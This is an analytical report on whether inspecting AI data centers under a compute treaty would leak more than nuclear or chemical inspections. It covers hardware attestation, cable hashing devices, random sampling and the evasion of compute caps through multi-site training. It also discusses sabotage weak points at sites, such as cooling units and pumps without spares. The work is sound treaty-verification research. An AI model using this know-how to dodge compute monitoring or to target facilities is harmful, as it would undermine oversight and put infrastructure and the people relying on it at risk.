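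Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 100,000 chips and that 30,000 of them run research jobs that could stop at any time. A rival with only the activity records might think that the army could have 30,000 chips within hours. But if only 4,000 are in rooms approved for Secret work, the army could not use the rest for that work until someone prepared more space. A rival that also knew about the rooms would see that they were the bottleneck, and that delaying the builders would do as much harm as blocking a shipment of chips.

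Activity at a known military cage might also give warning of an operation. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. The reports don't give the amount of computing used, so it is unclear whether such work would stand out on a power meter. A sudden jump in the cage's power use could also have an innocent cause, such as a software test.

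### What Iran knew when it attacked Amazon

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike, which apparently landed nearby, damaged a third in Bahrain. Fortune describes this as probably the first time anyone had deliberately attacked data centers from the air during a conflict.

Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the sites were still offline in mid-September. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked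 to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

Iranian media said the Amazon strikes were meant to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites had such a role, and Just Security found no public evidence that they did. An American procurement rule, *Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*, requires cloud companies to keep government data in the United States or on military premises unless an official authorizes an exception. The rule makes American military use of the Gulf sites less likely but does not rule it out, and other countries' armed forces could have used them.

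Iran therefore had the buildings' locations and the owner's name, which was all it needed. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life, and it could do both without knowing who the tenants were. An attacker trying to weaken a particular army would need to know the tenants, and an inspector might have a list of them.

Such a list would also have legal consequences. Under the laws of war, attackers must presume that a data center is civilian when in doubt. It can become a lawful target if an army is using it and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. As Just Security explains, the United States and Israel then treat the whole building as military, while the International Committee of the Red Cross also wants attackers to weigh the harm to civilian servers inside. A building could therefore lose its legal protection if a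 leaked inspection report named a military tenant, though a report that found no such tenant might help to protect it.

### Bombs, sabotage and timing

Tenant lists go out of date quickly because cloud companies can move jobs to another region. After the March strikes, Amazon advised its customers to move theirs. A locked cage for Secret work is much harder to move, so knowing which hall it is in would stay useful for longer.

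An attacker who only wants to shut down a site may not need to know what is inside. Cottier and Bye found the cooling units at Huawei's Horinger site in satellite images, and chips cannot run for long without cooling. Sharing the location of a missile silo was tolerable because the silo had thick walls, which a data center lacks. A data center's main protection may be that its work can continue elsewhere. Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry make it hard to attack effectively. A country with one or two large sites would be in much more danger.

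Inspectors could contribute more to sabotage. They might notice details that satellites miss, such as which pump has no spare, which contractor has keys to the control room, or which network link carries most of the traffic. Sabotage is also harder to deter than bombing. Mueller points out that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but a state might hope to keep a smaller attack secret, and an attacker who doesn't expect to be identified is hard to deter.

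The example rule's advance declarations would create a risk even without a visit. A government that feared a rival's next model would want to strike before the training run finished and someone copied the weights elsewhere. From the declaration, it would learn roughly when that would happen, and also where to strike if the declaration named the site. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring only a range of dates, or by having the declaring country give the site's name only to the secretariat, but monitors would then have less information to check the run against.

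### Moving military work out of inspectors' reach

Governments could keep military computing at separate sites and exempt those sites from inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places when possible. The United States has been doing the opposite. In October 2025 the Air Force offered companies about 3,100 acres on five bases for AI data centers. Inspectors would have to enter a military base even to visit a purely commercial data center there.

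Military exemptions are already common in AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found them across its sample, including the European Union's exclusion of systems made only for military, defense or national security purposes. Any rules that do apply to exempt systems are often unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they exist.

Exempt sites would be an obvious place to cheat on the example rule, because a company or an army could train a large model there, carry the weights out on a drive and run the model anywhere.

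One reply is to cap the exempt computing. Suppose a country may exempt 5,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations per second and running at 40% of top speed. A training run of 10^26 calculations would take

10^26 ÷ (5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 19 months. A developer in a close race would be unlikely to wait that long. But if the cap applied to each site separately, 20 such sites working together could finish in 29 days. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, the cap has to cover the whole country. A lower threshold would also weaken it, because a run of 10^25 calculations would take the original 5,000 chips only 58 days.

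Inspectors could check a cap on exempt chips without going inside by metering the site's power supply, though governments would have to lower the power limit as chips became more efficient. Choosing the size of the cap is harder. An army that uses AI every day may need far more than 5,000 chips, and an allowance big enough for its ordinary work could also be big enough for a secret training run. In that case, a cap alone can't satisfy both governments. They could also limit the links between groups of exempt chips, as Scher and Thiergart propose for other data centers, but someone would then have to go inside to check the cables.

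Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for exempting military work while keeping track of its size. Under the standard agreement, a country without nuclear weapons can take uranium out of inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as fueling a submarine. It must tell the IAEA the total amount and composition of its uninspected material, but doesn't have to reveal secrets about the submarine. A similar rule for AI would require each government to report its total exempt computing. Its rivals would learn something about its military capacity, though much less than from the workload records.

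*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes the opposite approach and proposes monitored compute limits only for military AI, which would spare commercial developers. The proposal rests partly on the hypothesis that computing power is a better guide to risk in military systems than in AI generally. Even if that is true, monitors would have to start with the sites governments most want to keep closed. Harack and colleagues want verification that can cover even very sensitive uses, but they expect detailed rules for AI weapons to remain politically difficult.

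Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading countries and companies agree to run military AI on distinctive hardware and isolated networks. If exempt sites could use only that hardware, a commercial laboratory would find it harder to hide a training run there. But the more clearly a government separates its military computing, the easier it is for an enemy to work out which building to attack.

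## Can an inspection prove compliance without exposing the rest?

An inspection would expose much less if the inspectors left with only the answer to their question. Weapons scientists have been building equipment to do this since around 1990. AI researchers have borrowed their ideas and face the same main difficulty, which is that two rival governments have to rely on the same machine.

### A green light for a warhead

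Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector beside a closed container can help show whether it holds a warhead. The reading also contains clues to the warhead's design. In 1989 American scientists measured a warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, with Soviet permission, and could work out which forms of uranium and plutonium it contained.

An information barrier keeps such a reading from the inspectors. A computer in a shielded box compares the detector's measurements with limits that both governments have agreed on, and a green or red light shows whether the object passed, but not by how much. Cutting the power erases the measurements. One limit requires plutonium to have no more than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, as weapons material does.

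From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries had surplus weapons plutonium in shapes that were still secret, and the IAEA needed a way to monitor it without learning those shapes. The partners chose three tests: whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. They also drafted a model agreement, but neither government signed an agreement based on it. In a related demonstration at Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists measured a real weapon component in front of Russian visitors, who saw only indicator lights and not the measurements.

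Britain and Norway began designing a barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it get them, so the Norwegians could not see any design information. In 2009 the two countries rehearsed dismantling a mock warhead, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

These projects showed that the equipment could work when the participants wanted it to succeed. No arms control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead.

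### Who builds the box?

If the inspectors build the box, the host can't be sure that it won't secretly store or transmit the full reading. If the host builds it, the inspectors can't be sure that the light won't turn green whatever is in the container.

One remedy is to make several copies of the measuring device. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle, but not the one they used, in case it has stored sensitive information. This works only if they can recognize a rigged device. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Cankaya judges that thirty years of attempts to build electronics that both sides trust have failed for all but extremely minimal chips.

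Researchers at Princeton tried two ways around this. One was to build a barrier using the 6502, a 1970s processor also used in the Apple II, because its designers were very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection.

The other was to avoid electronics in the detectors by using tubes of gel in which a passing neutron can leave a visible bubble. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each tube with enough bubbles that a real warhead should bring every tube to about the same total. If the warhead should add 300 bubbles to one tube and 700 to another, the host starts them at 700 and 300, so both finish at about 1,000. The inspectors see the same total in every tube and learn nothing about the warhead's shape, while a fake with a different shape would produce uneven totals.

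The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose which set to use on a reference warhead and which to use on the object they are testing. The inspectors would therefore probably catch a host that had given the detectors false starting counts. The team tested the method in 2016 on blocks of metal. In a real inspection, the inspectors would still need a reference warhead that they believed was genuine.

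Both solutions are hard to apply to AI chips. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors, while a leading AI chip has tens of billions. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to examine all of those transistors without destroying the chip, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors therefore can't verify the remaining chips by dismantling a few copies.

Data centers also give off no natural signal that inspectors could use the way they use gamma rays from nuclear material. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts the neutron readings taken under the INF Treaty with AI models, whose weights and code give no outward sign of whether a model will obey an order. Checking the example rule requires knowing only how much the chips computed, but something inside the chips or on the cables between them still has to record that.

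### Signed statements from the chip

Some AI chips already contain a secret key that is supposed to never leave the chip. When the chip starts up, it makes a short summary of the software it has loaded and signs the summary with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the summary came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. The summary can identify a program without showing its code.

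A feature called confidential computing builds on this. The host and the monitoring state first review the checking program. The host then loads its secret data in encrypted form, and the chip runs the program and outputs only the agreed result. For the example rule, the result might be that a job used fewer than 10^26 calculations.

Nvidia has included this feature since its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, so Harack and colleagues see a chance of introducing it quickly. But they note that Nvidia doesn't intend the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which the host of an inspection could attempt because the chips would be in its own building. MIRI warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state. China would also have to trust keys installed by an American company, and the United States would have the same problem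 with Huawei's chips.

Chipmakers could design better features for verifying a treaty, but Harack and colleagues expect that the new chips would then take several years to replace enough of the old ones. To prove that the new chips contained nothing hidden, designers and manufacturers might have to show inspectors some of their most valuable secrets.

### Fingerprints from the cable

Monitoring equipment outside the chip can be much simpler. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from data. Changing the data even slightly changes the hash, and nobody can practically recover the data from the hash.

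The check would work like this:

1. The device calculates a hash for each batch of data that enters or leaves.
2. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the monitoring state through a separate optical fiber.
3. A splitter on that fiber gives the host an identical copy of the light. The host has kept the original data, so it can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that they are all the device sent.
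4. Later, the monitoring state picks some of the hashes. The host puts the matching data into a secure checking facility, which confirms that the data fits the hashes and then examines it.

This nearly solves the problem of the box. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together. It has no software, and either side can inspect it under a microscope. The host doesn't have to trust that the monitoring state's electronics won't leak secrets, because it can see everything they send.

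The monitoring state would still learn a little. If the device sends one hash per batch, the number of hashes roughly shows how much traffic the site handles. Cankaya suggests that the host could also label groups of hashes, for example as answers to customers or file downloads, so that the monitoring state can choose what to check. Each label would reveal a little more about the business.

Large training runs are harder to monitor than work serving customers, because most of their traffic never leaves the building. Cankaya writes that either the monitored area would have to be as large as the whole cluster used for the run, or the devices would have to handle the much faster cables inside the cluster.

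Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation that handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. They point out that other engineers have built similar equipment that works at the higher speed, and estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Re-running a sample

Hashes can show that the host has produced the original data, but someone has to repeat part of the work to check whether the chips did what the host says.

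Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a small data center in a neutral country. Both governments would inspect its hardware and monitor the building. The host's code, data and saved models would arrive encrypted. Computers inside would compare them with the earlier hashes, run the agreed checks, release the result and delete everything. Neither side could remove data without the other's consent, and each might reserve the right to wipe the machines if it feared an attack.

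Cankaya would put the checking facility inside the host's data center, so the host's secrets would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The facility would have at least three small clusters of computers: one the host trusts, one the monitoring state trusts and one a third party trusts. All three would receive the same data and repeat the same job, and a result would leave the facility only if all three outputs matched. The facility might fit into three racks.

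A rival's computer would then process unencrypted model weights inside the host's building. Cankaya thinks leaking even a few bits there could be serious, and each additional facility adds another place where a leak could happen. A single neutral facility would be easier to guard but would hold secrets from many sites.

Powerful chips have to do the heavy calculation in either facility, and both governments might distrust them. Cankaya proposes giving such a chip the inputs but not the result the host has claimed, so that a dishonest chip can't copy it. A much simpler computer then compares the chip's result with the host's.

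Random sampling keeps most of the host's work out of the facility. The site in the earlier example had 100,000 chips that were busy for 90 days, and a secret run of 10^26 calculations would account for about 32% of that work. If the monitoring state picks moments of chip time at random, and repeating the work always exposes a false record, a small sample can be enough, as with the uranium containers at an enrichment plant. The chance that eight samples all miss the run is 0.68^8, or just under 5%. If the threshold were 10^25, the run would be only 3.2% of the work, and the monitoring state would need 92 samples for about the same chance of detecting it. Those samples would still be a tiny part of what the site did in three months, though each might include code and a saved copy of a model.

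In practice, two computers can get slightly different results from the same job because they round numbers in a different order. Cankaya thinks an exact match is possible if the host records the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed at once. Even then, a mismatch could be a violation or a fault. The two governments would need a procedure to find out which, and Cankaya expects it to involve "escalating levels of disclosure". An innocent host with unreliable equipment could therefore have to reveal more than a guilty one whose records happened to pass.

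### How soon could this be ready?

| Method | What the monitoring state receives | Stated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by existing chips | A signed statement about the software and an agreed result | Available on some chips, but perhaps not secure enough against a state (Harack and colleagues) |
| Attestation by new chips | The same | Several years (Harack and colleagues) |
| Monitoring hardware outside the chip | Hashes | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues) |
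| A secure processor added beside each chip | An agreed answer about the chip's work | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation (Scher and Thiergart) |
| A jointly checked data center | The result of the checks | Construction could start at once, but some security problems have no publicly known solution (Harack and colleagues) |

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computations, but could do so after five years of serious effort. That month, Baker and colleagues listed the parts that engineers still have to develop, including suitable network devices, tamper-proof server enclosures and the small trusted clusters for repeating work. Of their six ways of verifying an agreement, only those that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programs, need little preparation.

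These estimates come from people who want the technology to exist, and they mostly cover engineering. The warhead projects suggest that other steps may take longer than the engineering. Scientists had demonstrated a working system by 2000, but governments still haven't used one in a treaty.

### Counting what leaks

A clear advantage of digital checks over guided tours is that engineers can calculate the most information that could leak. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private files inside a secure part of a computer and answers questions about them. According to Cankaya, it can reply only true, false, unsure or error, so each answer carries at most two bits of information. A cap on the number of questions limits a hostile questioner to about 80 bits per session.

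A two-terabyte file of model weights contains 16 trillion bits. At 80 bits a session, copying it would take 200 billion sessions, so this auditor would protect model weights very well, but short secrets much less well. Nine bits are enough to identify one day in a year, such as the planned release date of a new model, and a single bit could confirm that a site has a military tenant. Inspections therefore have to limit the subjects of the questions as well as their number.

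Another version of the auditor sends requests to more powerful AI models run by outside companies. That may suit an investor examining a firm before buying it, but a government is unlikely to let a rival's questions about its laboratories pass through those companies' servers.

Zero-knowledge proofs are mathematical procedures that could, in theory, let the host convince the monitoring state that a statement is true without revealing anything else, including the data behind it. They don't require a shared facility, but they take far more computation than the work they verify. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. The processing itself takes about 5 × 10^13 calculations, which the same chip can do in under a second. Random sampling would reduce the computation needed, since the host would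 have to prove only a few of its claims.

Some limits may also remain even with faster chips. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier results showing that a calculation that consults an outside source can't always be checked quickly, even if nothing needs to be kept secret. Harack and colleagues expect their own scheme to have similar trouble with AI systems that use the internet as they work. Developers now train models on tasks that involve outside tools, so this could affect some of the runs an inspector most wants to check.

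### What the host could verify

Daley thinks it is not enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they don't need. The monitoring system has to separate the compliance answer from everything else, and the host has to be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Daley calls this requirement filterability. A technical body would state in advance what each channel could reveal, then test the channels by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data.

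Daley cites a study that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it "remains conjecture" whether the same could be done for a whole agreement with a hostile state.

A commercial system comes close to part of what Daley wants. Companies offering private AI services sometimes have to see some customer data, for example to investigate a failure. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents a design that lets customers inspect each disclosure and confirm that the list of disclosures is complete and unaltered. A host state would want the same kind of list. But the system relies on secure areas inside chips, and cloud customers don't usually expect an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

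The splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' design would let a host verify what a device had collected and sent. Verifying what a rival government has kept is much harder, because neither Beijing nor Washington can check whether the other has deleted a file as promised. A cautious host would therefore send only data it could tolerate the other side keeping forever.

That matters because, as Daley warns, a rival could combine stored records with other data and reanalyze them years later with better AI. The danger differs from one kind of record to another. A rival can keep studying readable records, such as power readings, labels and the dates of declared runs. Hashes should give away very little however good the analysis becomes, provided the two sides use a modern method. (Harack and colleagues note that some older ones have weaknesses that could in theory let the monitoring state learn something.)

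Cankaya wants future software to reexamine old records because it might find violations that today's programs miss. In that design, the host keeps the readable data and the monitoring state keeps the hashes, so any new analysis must happen in the checking facility, where the host can see what comes out. This answers much of Daley's concern about stored data, but a rival could still draw conclusions about the host from a long series of results.

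### Software and human visitors

An escorted visitor sees whatever the host has failed to cover. Even at Votkinsk, where the scanner blanked out most of the missile, the Americans still got a picture. A program that checks compliance can release only a single word, and both governments can read its code before it runs. Harack and colleagues add that people can wipe a computer's memory afterward, but not an inspector's.

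Harack and colleagues nevertheless see a use for people when an automatic check gives an unclear result. An assessor could examine selected material in the neutral data center and send out one bit per judgment, a yes or no. Afterward, the assessor might have to avoid jobs with governments and leading AI companies for several years. In an extreme case, the assessor might have to live in a monitored location for years, which the researchers admit would be unworkable in most situations. Microsoft and Huawei have set a milder precedent by letting governments examine their source code in controlled rooms.

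The case for software is strongest when everything works, but a failure could expose far more than a visit would. A flaw in a checking facility might release all two terabytes of a model's weights, which no inspector could memorize. Harack and colleagues write that no civilian AI data center is believed to be secure against a serious attack by a capable state, and a facility holding several countries' secrets would be an obvious target.

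Governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to do without most of this equipment. Scher and Thiergart point out that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so inspectors could count chips, read meters and question staff. An agreement signed before the technology was ready would therefore expose more about the data centers than one signed a few years later, unless the governments accepted weaker checks in the meantime.

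## Which secrets would do more damage if they leaked?

Inspectors who only counted chips at an AI data center would probably do less military damage than inspectors at a missile base. But if they also left with the weights of an unreleased model, the damage would probably exceed that of any weapons inspection on record. Reading workload records would do an amount of damage between these two, depending mostly on how well the host could filter the records.

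The table compares what a normal inspection exposes at each kind of site. The last row is hypothetical. It assumes escorted visitors can count chips, read meters and see unfiltered workload records, but can't see code or weights. The entries in the last two columns are rough judgments.

| Site | What a normal inspection exposes | Who owns the secret | What a rival gains | How long it stays useful | Unrelated secrets at the site |
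|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile base | Silo positions, warheads on each missile | The government | Better targeting and a better count of the force | Decades for a silo, less for a warhead count | Few, since the host can leave other buildings outside the boundary |
| Nuclear test site | The size of an explosion, preparations for it, perhaps hints about the device | The government | A better estimate of the other side's weapons | Decades | Some, including debris from earlier tests |
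| Chemical plant | Chemicals, quantities, pipework, some customers | A company | Clues to a process and a competitor's plans | As long as companies use the process | Some, including other products |
| Enrichment plant | Uranium going in and out, layout of the cascade hall | A company, often with government owners | An estimate of capacity | Years | Few |
| AI data center | Chips, power, activity, customers, lists of jobs | The operator, its tenants and perhaps an army | An estimate of capacity, warning of new models, hints about research | Years for power links, months for most research | Many, sometimes on the same chips |

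At several of these sites, inspectors worked within a few meters of something far more valuable that the host kept covered, such as a warhead or a centrifuge rotor. At a data center, the equivalents are the code and the model weights. A fair comparison therefore has to include what would be leaked if the protections failed.

### The case that data centers are more sensitive

Learning a missile's location lets a planner target it, but doesn't give the planner a missile. A government with a stolen warhead design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a weapon. Centrifuge designs and chemical processes are the nearest past equivalents to AI secrets, because they let a thief skip years of trial and error. But after Khan brought the centrifuge designs to Pakistan, engineers still had to find suppliers, build thousands of machines and keep them spinning.

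Someone who steals an AI model's weights doesn't need a factory to copy them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that such a theft might erase years of a country's technological lead. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) contrasts weights with the cheap drones flown in Ukraine. Drones require production, logistics, operators and maintenance, whereas anyone can copy weights across the world, and the owner has little hope of getting them back.

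The thief does need chips. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. There are 2.8 trillion of them, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 calculations per second and works at a tenth of that speed. At Ostrovsky's figure of 10^14 calculations per answer, the chips could produce

64 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ 10^14 = 64 answers per second,

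or about 5.5 million a day. That would be plenty for an intelligence agency. A government that wanted to use the model across its whole economy would need hundreds or thousands of times as many chips, so it would gain much more from the theft if it already had large data centers.

A visitor can carry away research methods more easily than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods also exist in documents, messages and people's heads. They can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts in the study considered human spying highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. At the two highest of the study's five security levels, a company might have to restrict its own researchers' travel and communications, which would be hard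 to reconcile with letting foreign inspectors interview them.

A leak at a data center could also harm more organizations than a leak at a nuclear plant. One set of records from a shared site might expose a bank, two competing AI developers and an army. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers apart from both ordinary data centers and military sites. That would remove some of these tenants, but not the other AI developers who rent chips in the same building.

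### How fast do AI secrets go stale?

In the 2020s, Iran was still enriching uranium in centrifuges descended from a design that A. Q. Khan stole in the 1970s. AI secrets seem to lose their value much faster.

One way to put a value on stolen weights is to ask how much computation the thief would otherwise need to train an equally good model. That amount falls as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a sixfold fall each year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If the amount falls by a factor of r each year, it halves every

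12 × ln 2 ÷ ln r months.

If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, it halves about every seven and a half months. It halves about every four and a half months if the yearly fall is sixfold, and about every two months if it is sixtyfold. At the sixfold rate, matching a model that took 10^26 calculations to train would take 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

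Averages like these may hide large differences between secrets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs. If future progress works the same way, most research secrets will be worth little and a few will be worth a great deal, especially to a rival with many chips, and the host may not know which ones to cover.

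Another measure of a secret's value is how long it takes before anyone can download an equally good model for free. Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in capability is still substantial, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other tests give longer delays. The British government's AI Security Institute found that open models trailed the leading ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten in 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have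 seen. British and American government testers rated Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

These figures suggest that stealing the best public model today would put a thief roughly four to ten months ahead of the models anyone can download. But that lead is measured from a model's release, and the weights exist before then. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* A thief who copied the weights at that point would have had a longer lead.

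Buck, writing on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that working inside a leading AI company is about as informative as seeing two and a half months into the future. The estimate is about information useful for making AI safe, so it may understate what a competitor would gain. Buck also thinks the advantage could grow if AI greatly speeds up research, because companies would then make much more progress in two months.

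These estimates are hard to reconcile with warnings that theft could save a rival years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also give such a warning, as does *AI Security Priorities*, but both describe a possibility rather than a measurement. The time saved depends heavily on who the thief is. A Chinese laboratory a few months behind the leader would probably save months, while a country with no advanced laboratory could save years.

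Research secrets lose their value quickly, so negotiators could protect them by delaying inspectors' access to records. A company could hand over hashes of its records at once and let inspectors read the records six months later, when a competitor would learn much less from them. This might deter cheating, but it wouldn't give the early warning that the example rule is meant to provide. The delay also wouldn't protect a site's location or power links, which can stay the same for years.

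### The case that data centers are less sensitive

Satellite images already show rivals a large data center's location and approximate power supply, so an inspection that confirmed them would do little harm. Rivals also have other ways to learn about research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a laboratory with fewer chips can catch up, none of which requires an inspector: improve its own methods and data faster, reproduce the leaders' innovations, or train on the output of the leaders' models. An inspection would add to the leaks, but a company that already loses staff to competitors and sells access to its models has fewer secrets left to protect than a weapons laboratory does.

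A competitor can also wait for prices to fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) grouped models by their scores on a science test and tracked the cheapest model in each group. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Some of that fall may reflect competition rather than better technology, but either way, anyone who waits can soon buy cheaply what they might otherwise have taken a serious risk to steal.

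The most valuable files at a data center are among the easiest to keep from visitors, because an inspector can count chips without logging in to anything. In 2023 Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs would raise secrecy problems no worse than the ones governments had managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes secure checking methods that engineers are still developing.

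Vaynman and Volpe warn that AI inspections would expose too much, but their chapter for Kreps and colleagues also assumes that major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time. If so, no country has much of a lead to lose when a research secret leaks. Their warning about military weaknesses would still stand, because a flaw in a widely used military system could remain exploitable long after the model was out of date.

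### Chips and missiles

For a company, a leak would do more damage the more access inspectors had, from the location and power supply to the chip count, the activity readings, the workload records and finally the code and weights. For a country expecting an attack, the order could be almost the reverse, because a bomber needs to know where the site and its cooling units are but has no use for the training code.

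A chip count is the closest equivalent to a missile count, but leaking it would probably do less damage. It would help a rival estimate how much computing a country could use for business, research or war, and rivals already have a rough idea of the number, although the range for Huawei's Horinger site was wide. A leaked warhead count would help an attacker choose targets, and a country may depend on those weapons for its survival.

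The evidence therefore supports the view that leaking a chip count would do less military damage than leaking a missile count, at least for now. The chip count would reveal more about a country's economy, because a missile count reveals almost nothing about its industry. The military ranking could change if an army came to depend on a few data centers. Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces that consider AI chips crucial to their power won't want a rival to know where all the chips are.

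### Workload records and production lines

American inspectors never entered the production line at Votkinsk, so a chemical plant is a better comparison for workload records. A chemical inspector sees part of one company's process and may be able to guess some of the rest. An inspector with a cloud company's full, unfiltered records would see what many customers were doing, including failed experiments and possibly military jobs. A leak of those records would do more damage than a leak of what an inspector learns on a normal visit to a chemical plant.

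The ranking reverses if good filters limit what inspectors see. An inspector who receives only hashes and a yes or no answer from an AI data center learns less than one who walks past the pipes and gauges at a nuclear or chemical site. But until someone shows that such filters can withstand a hostile government, a host state should judge its risk by what would leak if the filters failed.

### Weights and warheads

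Inspectors would not normally see a warhead's design or a model's weights. If both leaked anyway, the warhead design would stay useful for decades, while models as good as the stolen one might be freely available within a year.

Which leak is worse depends on what a country can do with a lead of several months. If a leading model can speed up work on its successor, a thief might use the stolen copy to catch up and then keep pace, and it would matter much less that the copy itself loses value. If a short lead could also give one country a lasting military advantage, losing the model's weights might be worse than losing any single weapon design.

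James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could give a country that kind of advantage over a nuclear power. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it had never tested in reality. The defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably or disconnect systems from networks. On this view, a country could still deter an invasion after losing its best model, but perhaps not after revealing the positions of its missile submarines.

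Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using advanced AI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Stolen weights could reach such groups if the thief resold or published them. The original owner could not then monitor how the groups used the model or cut off their access.

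## Would governments resist data center inspections more than weapons inspections?

No government has yet had to decide whether to let a rival's inspectors into its AI data centers, so forecasts of how hard governments would resist rely on the record of nuclear inspections. Baker finds that record encouraging, but Vaynman and Volpe think AI is too different for it to be a good guide.

### Objections that governments have already overcome

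Baker considers rules on training runs that need very large numbers of specialized chips. Inspectors would check these rules through features built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of activity. The argument has four steps:

1. List the objections that governments raised when they negotiated nuclear inspections.
2. Pick out those most likely to cause trouble for AI. Baker ends up with secrecy, cost, and the lack of precedents and legal powers.
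3. For each one, look for a nuclear agreement that faced at least as much difficulty, and that governments adopted and ran successfully.
4. Where AI looks harder than any nuclear case, ask what preparation would bring it down to that level.

Baker points out that nearly every country has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy facilities are, and that governments have let inspectors work close to centrifuges and warheads. Checking chips is harder, because inspectors would need a way to check them without exposing data or software.

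Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large data centers would be about as expensive and disruptive as the nuclear safeguards governments already accept, or less so. Nuclear inspections grew in stages. The IAEA's first system covered only research and experimental reactors, and governments at that time would have considered an unannounced visit an intolerable breach of sovereignty. Such visits later became an important part of the IAEA's work.

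Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing secure, affordable checks that protect private information, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly when they want to.

Engineers have made progress on the first preparation, but nobody has shown that their tools can withstand a hostile government. Governments have not started on the second.

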